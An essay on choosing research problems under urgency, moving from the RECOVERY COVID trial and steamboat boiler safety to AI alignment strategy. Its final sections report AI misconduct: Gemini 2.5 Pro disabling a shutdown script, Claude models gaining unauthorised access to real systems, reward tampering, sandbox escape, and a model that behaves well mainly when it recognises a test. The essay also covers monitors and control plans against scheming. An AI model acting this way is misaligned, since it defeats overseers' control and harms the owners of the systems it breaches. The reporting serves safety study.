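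Doctors can still learn a great deal from a guess if they test it properly. In Britain the RECOVERY trial randomly assigned hospital patients with COVID-19 to one of several treatments or to usual care alone. It began on 19 March 2020 and had enrolled 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals by 8 June. One of the treatments was dexamethasone, a cheap, long-established steroid that reduces inflammation. Doctors disagreed about giving it because steroids also weaken the body's defences against infection. The organisers announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 89 days after the trial began.

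*Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that 22.9% of patients given dexamethasone with usual care died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those given usual care alone. The benefit depended on how ill the patients were. Among those on mechanical ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it, so treating eight such patients would save about one life. Patients who needed no help with breathing did not benefit. In that group, 17.8% died with the drug and 14% without it, and the trial could not rule out that the drug had harmed them.

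From a theory of inflammation, doctors could hardly have worked out exactly where to draw that line, and they could not have worked out the dose. The RECOVERY researchers later found that higher doses of steroids harmed patients who were short of oxygen but not on breathing support, according to *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*.

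The organisers could start quickly because they had prepared. Peter Horby, one of the trial's leaders, heard of the outbreak through an existing research network on 31 December 2019 and was soon helping colleagues in Wuhan run the first randomised trials, according to a case study his university submitted to REF 2021, a national research assessment. The design also saved time, because one group on usual care served as the comparison for several drugs and the organisers could drop a drug that failed without starting a new trial. Eleven days before the dexamethasone result, they had announced that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had become very popular, did not help.

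### Trials too small to inform anyone

RECOVERY was unusual. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 trials in the first 100 days. Half of them planned to enrol 120 people or fewer, and 110 tested hydroxychloroquine alone. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, said in January 2021 that only about 5% of more than 400 trials were both randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer (PharmTech, 2021).

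Suppose 20% of patients die under usual care and a new drug would cut that by a quarter, to 15%. A trial needs 906 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, which found a median planned group size of 134. Dexamethasone had a smaller overall effect, reducing deaths by about a ninth, and the same kind of calculation gives about 3,700 patients in each of two equal groups. Most of the early trials were too small to reliably detect the effect of the drug that turned out to matter most.

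A small trial can do harm as well as waste effort. If 50 research teams each test a useless drug on 100 people, one or two will probably get an apparently good result by chance, and doctors may act on it. Each small trial also enrolls patients who could have joined a larger one.

The philosopher Alex John London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman had seen this coming. London and Kimmelman (2020), in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, published in *Science* while RECOVERY was still recruiting, attacked the idea that an emergency justifies lower standards. People who held that idea usually said that large randomised trials are not always feasible or ethical when patients are dying. London and Kimmelman answered that a trial is worth running in an emergency only if it meets the same conditions as at any other time. *Back to WHAT?* lists the five they proposed:

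- The trial should address an important gap in the evidence.
- Its design should be rigorous.
- The researchers should decide how they will analyse the data in advance, and then do it that way.
- They should report the results fully and promptly.
- They should have a credible chance of recruiting enough patients while the answer can still affect decisions.

Urgency appears only in the last two conditions, and it makes them stricter. The example given is hydroxychloroquine, for which more than 18 trials in North America planned to enrol over 75,000 patients to test nearly the same hypothesis. The trials therefore competed with one another for patients and left other drugs untested.

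Duplication may have been a sensible precaution, since nobody knew in April 2020 which trials would finish, and independent trials can check one another. With steroids, though, six other randomised trials found no difference in deaths, and the combined evidence depended heavily on RECOVERY, according to *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*. Other steroid trials stopped after RECOVERY published its result, so doctors around the world were relying mostly on one study.

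That is a good argument for two or three large trials, but not for hundreds of small ones. Researchers could have made many of the small trials useful by combining their data, but this only works if the trials measure the same things. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* points out that experts agreed on a standard set of outcomes for COVID-19 trials only after the first wave, too late for the early trials.

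The episode also counts somewhat against Polanyi's view that scientists work well together because each can see what the others are doing. Public registers listed the trials, so everybody could see that hydroxychloroquine already had plenty of attention. But doctors tend to run trials in their own hospitals, with the patients and drugs available there, and running a small trial may do more for their careers than enrolling patients in someone else's. RECOVERY avoided this because a national health service could ask 176 hospitals to follow a single protocol. A central organiser can therefore help even when scientists already agree on the standards, as long as it organises the test without deciding the answer.

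### How far a trial can replace an explanation

Randomised trials give medicine rules for an acceptable solution even where nobody has a theory of the disease. These rules partly replace what Kuhn thought only a paradigm could provide. A molecular biologist and an AIDS activist may disagree about nearly everything else and still agree that a drug works if fewer of the people who took it died. But a paradigm also gives researchers a reason to expect success, and the rules of a trial do not, so they gave doctors no reason to try dexamethasone rather than hydroxychloroquine.

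Trials work best when the outcome is common and comes soon. COVID-19 met both conditions in hospital patients, a quarter of whom died within four weeks. If a disease kills only 2% of patients, a trial of a drug that prevents a quarter of those deaths needs nearly 11,000 people in each group. Liver cancer can appear decades after a hepatitis B infection, so researchers who tested the vaccine could not wait to see whether it prevented cancer. They checked whether vaccinated people caught the virus, and relied on other evidence that the virus caused the cancer.

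The Concorde trial showed that such a substitute can mislead, since higher cell counts did not mean longer lives. Only a longer trial or a better understanding of the disease could reveal this. Researchers who must judge a treatment before its real effects appear therefore depend on knowing how the disease works, which usually takes longer to learn than a trial takes to run.

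## How engineering chose problems under pressure

Kuhn listed engineers first among the people who must take up urgent problems whatever tools they have. Like the doctors who gave dexamethasone, engineers have often found ways to work without an explanation. They ran steam boilers for more than a century before physicists had a good theory of heat, and they designed propellers that no theory could describe accurately. For the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, however, physicists had worked out the most important theory before anyone set a deadline.

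### Steamboat explosions and the Franklin Institute

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and nine years later a boiler explosion killed several of the crew of the *Washington* on the Ohio River. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western rivers and 45 elsewhere in the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

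Most of these explosions happened at or near docks. A western steamboat's water pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, but the crew usually kept making steam to leave quickly. The water level in the boiler fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that rivermen knew explosions were linked to low water but did not know why.

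In 1830 a boiler explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed perhaps 60 people, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had just appointed a committee on boilers. The committee had no money for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist on the committee, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500. Historians consider this funding the first federal research grant.

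The committee built a small glass boiler, in which they could watch the water, and a larger iron one inside a furnace, to test what engineers already believed about explosions. One belief was that water touching overheated metal flashed into steam so violently that the boiler burst. When the committee added water to a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. They also showed that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler, which ruled out the popular idea that the hydrogen then exploded. In an abandoned quarry, they raised the pressure in a boiler slowly until it exploded, which disproved the belief among western steamboat men that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst one.

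French law required steamboats to carry a safety plug made of an alloy that melted at a set temperature. The committee found that steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which made the plug unreliable. Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube, so that heat could reach it but pressure could not. Meanwhile Walter Johnson, a Philadelphia chemist and geologist, measured how high temperatures affected the strength of iron, steel and copper. Nobody in America had done such work before, so he designed his own machines.

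The committee had started with an urgent question, why boilers explode, and divided it into smaller ones that a few people could answer with a furnace and some gauges. None of this required a theory of heat. Most of their findings were negative, but engineers learned from them which precautions were pointless.

### Laws, codes and the accident record

The Institute reported to Congress in 1836 and 1837, but Congress did not act until after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing well over 100 people. The law it then passed was the first federal safety regulation. Boat owners paid inspectors $5 for each inspection, but the law did not say what inspectors should look for. A stronger act in 1852 set up a federal inspection service, licensed engineers, and required safety valves and an adequate water supply. It limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required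 inspectors to test each boiler every year by pumping in water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would usually leak or split without exploding.

Langlois and his co-authors combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far people travelled. The table gives averages of their yearly rates.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Federal law |
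|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | None |
| 1833–37 | 23 | None |
| 1839–43 | 10 | Act of 1838 |
| 1847–51 | 9 | Act of 1838 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | Act of 1852 |

Travel was becoming safer before there was any law, though the public could hardly have noticed. Explosions rose from 4 in 1825 to 17 in 1848, but people travelled about 30 times as far, so explosions per mile fell.

The rate roughly halved around the time of the 1838 act, but Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect of the act once they allowed for the existing trend. They did find an effect of the 1852 act. Based on the earlier trend, they expected more than four times as many explosions per mile in 1853 as there actually were, though by 1860 the gap was less than twofold. The doctor pump, which fed water to the boilers while the boat was docked and came into wide use shortly before 1852, may explain some of the drop.

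They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. That is hard to reconcile with how slowly the research spread. Apart from the versions in the Institute's journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed, and confusion about the causes of explosions continued for years. The Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of long abstracts of it in 1849, but by then the explosion rate had already fallen by more than three-quarters since the late 1820s. Most of that improvement probably came from boilermakers and mechanics who made shafts more precisely and boilers easier to clean. They could keep improving the same machine because western builders had settled on one basic engine by the end of the 1830s.

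Practical engineers did not always accept help from officials. They revolted against the Evans safety guard, a controversial device that the Treasury introduced. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes the revolt as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service.

Factory boilers had a worse record later in the century. They became larger, and a typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers exploded during the 1880s. For 1880 alone, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, gives an insurance company's count of 170 explosions and 259 deaths, while ASME counts 159 explosions.

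In Britain, engineers and insurers had begun tracing such accidents to their causes. William Fairbairn attributed an explosion at Halifax in 1850 to weakness in one part of the boiler, according to the website Electric Scotland. By 1872 the chief engineer of an inspection and insurance company could publish a book of brief explosion records. An insurer pays for failures, so it has a reason to study them even when the boiler's owner would rather not.

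In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. ASME helped draft rules for the state and then wrote a national code, whose first edition is dated 1914. Some manufacturers opposed its limits on pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. But 49 American states and every Canadian province eventually adopted parts of the code into law. The code grew from 114 pages in the first edition to more than 16,000 in the 2001 edition.

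The number of lives the code saved is hard to estimate. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding but gives no accident figures. Boiler and pressure-vessel accidents killed between 8 and 21 people a year from 1992 to 2001, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*, compared with the 259 deaths in 1880. Deaths are a better comparison than accidents because modern accident totals include many failures too minor to be called explosions. Better steel, automatic controls and the replacement of factory steam engines by electric motors must also have contributed to the fall in deaths.

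### How the steam engine led to thermodynamics

The theory of heat eventually came, in part, from an engineering question. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained that although steam engines worked satisfactorily, attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance". He asked how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat, and whether another fluid, such as alcohol vapour, would do better than steam.

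Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, reasons that an engine produces work only when heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. He imagines an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. If another engine could get more work from the same heat, part of its output could drive the ideal engine in reverse and put all the heat back in the furnace. The rest would be unlimited work from nothing, which he takes to be impossible. So no engine can do better than the ideal one, and the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on the fluid it uses.

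In the modern formula, the greatest possible efficiency is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 150°C (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin) can turn at most 26% of its heat into work. Carnot wrongly thought heat was a fluid that the engine did not use up, but his conclusion still holds.

Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, argues that Sadi Carnot borrowed the plan for a fully general theory from his father, Lazare, who had already written one for ordinary machines. Lazare had found that machines waste least when their parts never collide abruptly, and that motions without such collisions can run in reverse. Sadi applied the same idea to differences of temperature.

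His problem also differed from the rivermen's. He was interested in fuel, and he mentions the danger of steam engines on ships only to say that people had greatly exaggerated it. The most useful thing steam engines gave physics was therefore a question of value to industry that he could answer at his own pace, without fixing any particular engine. Engine builders worked without the answer for a long time. Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes the gradual improvement of engines and the theory of heat as two developments that began in the early 1800s and did not meet until the 1850s.

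Kuhn named the concern with engines as one of three main factors behind the discovery of energy conservation, as Bowler and Morus (2020) recount. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference abstract from July 2026, calls his paper on the discovery as flawed as it was insightful and proposes different factors.

### Propellers without a full theory

Early aircraft designers needed propellers before anyone could calculate accurately how a given blade would perform. One early theorist had argued that designers would need an exact theory, because they had no store of past results like the one that shipbuilders used for marine propellers. William Durand and Everett Lesley, engineers at Stanford University, created such a store of results instead, in tests for the US government's aeronautics committee from 1916 onwards. Historians paid little attention to the tests until the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti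 made them a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He calls the method parameter variation, and it works like this:

1. Describe the shape of a blade by a few quantities, such as its width, its outline and its pitch. Pitch is how far the propeller would advance in one turn if it were a screw in solid wood.
2. Build models that cover combinations of these quantities. With three pitches and two versions of each of four other features, for instance, a full set has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 models, which is the number that Durand and Lesley tested first.
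3. Run each model in a wind tunnel at many airspeeds and rotation speeds, and measure its thrust and the turning force it needs.
4. Plot the results against the ratio V/(nD), where V is the airspeed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter.

The last step makes the data useful for aeroplanes that nobody has built. If the viscosity and compressibility of the air have little effect, propellers of the same shape but different sizes have the same efficiency at the same value of V/(nD). Suppose a designer needs a 2.5-metre propeller that turns 25 times a second at 45 metres per second, which gives a ratio of 45/(25 × 2.5) = 0.72. A 0.9-metre model in a wind of 30 metres per second has the same ratio when it turns about 46 times a second. The designer can look up each model's efficiency at 0.72, discard the models that don't suit the engine's power, and choose the most efficient of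 the rest.

None of this explains why one blade is better than another, but it takes more thought than trial and error, because someone has to decide which quantities to vary and know how to convert a model's results to full size. Each test was certain to produce an answer, and everybody agreed on what counted as a better propeller. The work therefore met Kuhn's two conditions for a puzzle, even though the engineers had no accepted theory that could predict the results.

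Durand and Lesley then tested 16 more model forms and a variable-pitch model, and compared models with five full-size propellers in flight, as they report in *Comparison of Tests on Airplane Propellers in Flight*. Engineers needed the flight tests to discover where models stopped predicting full-size performance well. Mixson (1928) found that propellers were consistently less efficient in flight than in model tests, probably because the blade tips moved faster. The air compresses as the tips approach the speed of sound, and the simple conversion from model to aeroplane ignores this.

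### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who want a crash programme for an urgent problem usually mention the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which put people on the moon. Both programmes met their deadlines, but the basic physics was known before they began.

Physicists learned at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and soon found that each split releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction conceivable. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Their estimate was far too low, but they were right that an aeroplane could carry such a bomb. By the time the US Army took over the work in 1942, physicists had good reason to think the problem had a solution, which the planners of the American search for a human cancer virus never had.

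Much of the engineering was still uncertain. Nobody knew the best way to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, so the project built plants for several methods at once. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium made in reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another. The Los Alamos laboratory had to reorganise around a much harder design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium.

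That same year the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, lost power soon after it started, because one of its waste products absorbed neutrons. DuPont's engineers had not foreseen this, but they had built about 2,000 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 or so in the physicists' design, to leave a margin for unknown problems. They filled the extra channels and the reactor ran.

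The project also used theory to decide which tests it could skip. It tested the plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, but used the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test because the physicists were confident of its simpler design. They could not test whether a bomb might set off a nuclear reaction that would burn up the atmosphere, a possibility some of them had raised in 1942. They relied instead on calculations that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it.

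In May 1961, when American astronauts had spent 15 minutes in space, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the moon by the end of the decade. The laws of motion had been familiar for centuries, and engineers had known since the early twentieth century how much fuel a rocket needs to reach a given speed. They did not know whether the moon's surface would support a lander until an unmanned spacecraft showed in 1966 that it would. They also had no adequate theory of the violent pressure waves that sometimes destroyed the F-1, the rocket's main engine. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the disturbances died away by themselves. This method, which took about 2,000 full-scale tests, resembles Durand and Lesley's work on propellers.

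Both programmes are famous because they worked. The US government also spent 15 years and about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, and cancelled the project in 1961 without having flown one. The physics of reactors was well understood by then, so settled theory does not guarantee success.

### How engineers cope with what they don't know

Engineers in all these cases used a few methods to make up for missing knowledge. A safety margin covers errors that nobody has identified, but only if they are smaller than the margin, so somebody must have at least a rough idea of how wrong the design could be. Systematic testing shows what works within the range of conditions tested, and the propeller tips show what can happen outside it.

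A code lets someone who does not understand boilers build a safe one. But it mostly records lessons from earlier failures, so it is less useful for a new kind of machine. Accident investigation can only start after an accident, and it needs people willing to publish the causes. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground in 1967, investigators blamed, among other things, the pure oxygen in the cabin and a hatch that opened inwards. NASA changed both and flew its next crew 21 months after the fire.

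These devices weaken Kuhn's contrast between engineers and scientists. Engineers do accept urgent problems, but much of their skill lies in finding a tractable part and protecting themselves against the rest.

### Whether alignment research resembles engineering

One alignment researcher has argued on a forum that his colleagues take too much interest in Kuhn's idea of preparadigmatic science and too little in complex engineering projects such as Apollo. He points out that Kuhn's ideas lack clear empirical support beyond Kuhn's own examples. He also argues that AI safety has a specific goal, which is to produce a very capable AI system that is good for humanity. He thinks safety researchers mostly agree on this goal and are confused about how to reach it, whereas physicists without a shared paradigm may disagree even about what an explanation is. He expects theories of AI agents to be messy,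 more like biology than physics, and expects much of the work to remain after researchers have a broad understanding. He does think Kuhn's picture suits interpretability better than other parts of the field, and that it will become more useful as researchers get better at measuring properties such as misalignment.

Agreement about goals helps, as it helped the propeller engineers. But case studies of engineering are no better statistical evidence than Kuhn's examples from science. Apollo is also a poor example for someone who doubts that alignment needs a paradigm, because the theory it depended on was already settled. Steamboats are a better example, because they became much safer while most of the people who built and ran them were wrong about why boilers exploded.

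A 2026 forum post tries to estimate how hard alignment is by comparing it with the work that went into other problems. It starts from a difficulty scale by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that includes the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. With help from language models, the post estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. People had put roughly 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety by 2026. The post concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, and perhaps 10–20% finished.

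The figures are very rough. Boiler inspectors' work makes up about two-thirds of the steam total, at an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. But the post bases this estimate on 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would come to at least 22,500 person-years if they worked full time.

The larger difficulty is that person-years measure effort, and a field can spend a great deal of effort without getting closer to a solution. The post's author estimates that P versus NP has taken only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far, less than steam-engine safety took, but mathematicians can't say whether they are near an answer. He recognises this and says the comparison fails if alignment needs a fundamentally new idea, though he doubts that it does. So the comparison depends on whether alignment needs such an idea, which is what people who call the field preparadigmatic are asking.

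The conditions that helped engineers may only partly hold for alignment. Repeated trials are mostly possible with current systems. Researchers can run a chatbot thousands of times, change its training and run it again, much as Durand and Lesley changed one feature of a blade at a time. But a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a boiler, might behave well only during tests, in which case researchers would learn little from more trials of the same kind.

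Engineering's reliance on survivable failures is a bigger problem for the comparison. Steamboat explosions killed thousands of people, but the survivors and their competitors learned from them. Alignment researchers can learn from the mistakes of present systems in the same way, but many of them worry most about losing control of a system far more capable than people, after which there might be nobody able to correct the design. In that respect the problem resembles the question of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which the bomb's designers settled by calculation because they could not test it safely.

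They could calculate the answer because they had a theory of nuclear reactions. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how training gives a system its goals. Machine learning has many methods and some regularities, but nothing that would let someone calculate in advance that a new system will be safe.

Alignment researchers also study systems that change quickly. Steamboat builders kept one basic engine for decades, and the record suffered when factory owners moved to larger boilers at higher pressures. AI developers replace their models within months or a year or two. According to the post, the first systems much more capable than people will probably be built on language models or something similar. If so, a good part of what researchers learn now will still apply. Propeller engineers had a similar reason for confidence, because the full-size blades had the same shape as the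 scale models, but they were still wrong about the tips.

Engineers without a theory learned from failures, and they relied on theory when they could not run enough trials. Researchers working on AI systems much more capable than today's may be short of both theory and trials. To use the engineers' methods, they would need weaker systems that fail in the same ways as the stronger ones, or a theory good enough to replace the first dangerous trial.

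## How alignment researchers choose problems when they expect little time

Builders of boilers and propellers could usually take more time when they needed more theory or trials. Alignment researchers don't know how much time they have, and the forecasts they read differ by decades.

### How long researchers think they have

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes one of the shorter forecasts. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (version of 19 October 2026) calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" the company's AI systems could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as robotics, weapons development and AI itself. "Plausible" is weaker than "likely", and Anthropic has a commercial reason to expect a lot from the AI it sells, but it does plan its own safety work around that date.

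Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had argued for similar dates for years. In April 2025 his AI Futures Project published a scenario called AI 2027, in which AI systems take over most AI research in 2027. The group has since revised its dates.

Forecasts of longer timelines usually assume that bottlenecks will slow progress. *Pathways to short TAI timelines* sets out the argument that AI systems that improve AI could lead, before 2035, to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Sceptics answer that each further improvement will take more effort once researchers have used up the easy ones. The report replies that progress could be fast enough to reach transformative AI by 2035 even without runaway growth.

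The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In a 2025 essay they described AI as a normal technology, like electricity, and argued that its effects will spread over decades because firms, hospitals and governments take a long time to change how they work.

These forecasts could both be right, because they are partly about different events. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly interested in when AI will change the wider economy, whereas Anthropic's forecast is about what a system could do for a research team. Alignment researchers mostly worry about the arrival of such a system, since one that can do AI research could cause trouble long before most hospitals have adopted it.

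### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

A researcher can plan for the shortest forecast without believing it. Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he gave 2027 as his median date for an AI system that could replace a top researcher at an AI company. He asked sceptical readers only to treat this as at least plausible, with a chance of more than about 10%, and thought that was enough to require a plan.

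He asks what he would advise a developer that expected to reach this point by 2027 and would accept no more than three months' delay. He assumes that researchers will make no major breakthrough in alignment before then and will have only somewhat better versions of their current tools, that governments will do little, and that nobody will stop racing. These assumptions exclude every problem whose solution needs a new idea.

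The plan has two minimum aims. One is to stop anybody, including the model itself, from copying the model out of the company. The other is to ensure that the first system that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, is not scheming (secretly working against its developers), unless they can detect or block what it does. The developers would then use this system for alignment research, and Hobbhahn imagines it compressing 100 years of human safety research into less than one.

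The items he ranks highest serve those two aims. He wants developers to keep the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, and to accept up to twice the cost in ordinary use, or five times in high-stakes use, so that people can still read and trust it. He wants monitors that watch this reasoning and the model's actions. He also wants a better understanding of how scheming starts and much more work on control, meaning safeguards that would hold even if the model were scheming. The rest of the list covers tests and security.

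Urgency led Hobbhahn to plan for 2027, and he then ordered much of the plan by how tractable the problems were. He likes monitors because they take little compute to run and because he thinks nobody had tried very hard to make them work. A linear probe, for instance, is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model, so a developer could run thousands of them with almost no extra compute. He puts fundamental research on interpretability and scalable oversight in a second tier. He wants it to continue, but with two or three years left he calls solving the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet".

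Under Hobbhahn's plan, researchers with a deadline could still leave some hard problems to a later generation, which would be AI systems that might exist within three years. He wonders whether people should spend time writing 100 project proposals for these systems to carry out. The plan depends on being able to trust the first such system, so it makes sense that he ranks work on scheming above the fundamentals.

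Some security defences take years to build but may not feel necessary until a company has automated its research, so a company that always works on whatever is most pressing won't have them in time. One reader pointed out that assuming governments won't react causes a similar problem, because it leaves out work that might make them react, such as explaining the risks to senior officials.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

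In July 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and said that, in Nanda's view, the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now work directly on problems they expect to matter when AI systems reach human-level general ability.

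Much of their disappointment came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the numbers inside a model into a large set of components, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each component stands for a recognisable concept. The team spent much of 2024 on this method and judged progress by how accurately a few components could rebuild the original numbers. The accuracy improved, but they could not tell how much that mattered. Results on specific tasks were mixed. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few components would cope better with unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. The method did help them discover unexpected things inside models, so they cut back on it without abandoning it.

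They illustrate the alternative with an episode at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer showed misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising a test. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find the pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They understood very little else about what was happening inside the model, and the sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

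Nanda's team now connects each project to a "North Star", a result that would help powerful AI go well, and to a proxy task, a test on current models that shows whether the project is getting closer to that result. If the goal is to stop future models behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but only for a set period, ideally two weeks. Then they look for a proxy task that confirms what they found, and they normally move on if they can't find one.

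They also try the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. They added a sentence giving shutdown priority over everything else, and the model then always complied.

A proxy task gives these researchers a rule for what counts as a solution, which Kuhn thought a paradigm provides. The rule can be bad. Nanda and colleagues mention a lie detector that catches only models that write down that they are about to lie. It could do very well on a test but fail against a model that deceives more carefully. They therefore advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could differ from the goal.

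The team gives both urgency and tractability as reasons. They see enough chance of human-level AI arriving within two to five years to particularly value work that would be useful by then. They also say they would work in much the same way if it were 20 years away, because they think research with quick feedback progresses faster over any period. The two reasons support each other because human-level AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems, which makes today's systems better stand-ins for it.

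Nanda and colleagues will also put off an important problem, as Kuhn's natural scientists would. They consider it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words, but they don't think they can study this productively yet because they are so unsure what such models will look like.

The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They recommend more practical work partly because they think most interpretability researchers already prefer to follow their curiosity. One critic answered that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, grants that the older approach is hard to argue for when people think time is short, because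 nobody can specify its benefits in advance. Critics also accuse the field of starting to pick easy problems.

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic, which did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually explores first and looks for a definite task at the end. Researchers on one project Lindsey supervised wanted to know what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They found a single direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to it, which gave them something to test. Nanda and colleagues think this approach suits Lindsey's team because its members have excellent judgement and can study new models before almost anybody else.

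### What funders ask for and where people work

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest private funder, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million within five months. Most of the areas involved experiments on existing models, but the list also included theory and new approaches to superhuman systems. The timetable suggests urgency, and the choice of areas suggests the funder also wanted work people could begin at once.

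The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from the government and several partners. The institute presented alignment as an urgent problem with too few people working on it, but it arranged much of its research agenda by discipline so that specialists in complexity theory or game theory could find questions suited to their tools. This is a sensible way to let researchers consider tractability again when they choose problems, because someone who can't judge whether alignment as a whole is solvable may be able to judge whether a particular problem in complexity theory is.

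Estimates of how many people work on each approach are rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. That would be 5% to 10% of the field if about 600 people did technical safety work that year. The review lists Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers under this approach, so the category is loosely defined.

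Interpretability as a whole is much larger, and Wiblin describes it as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Its large share of conference papers also suggests a large field, though some kinds of research produce papers much faster than others.

### Changes at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Both companies changed what their staff worked on in 2026, but some of the largest changes came before the summer's best-known incidents. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. A flawed environment can teach a model to cheat by rewarding it for something other than doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to these environments for about a month from April. It found problems in more than 10% of those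 in use and returned them to use only after staff had fixed them.

Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort in early April, which took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on security and safeguards. The company said the work was urgent because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Most teams had returned to their earlier work by early summer.

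On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A configuration error had left an outside organisation's test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests. Anthropic then paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models. For several weeks it also paused the riskier part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause.

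Anthropic's researchers also looked for a cause. They suspected that flawed training environments had contributed, so they trained a model on 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

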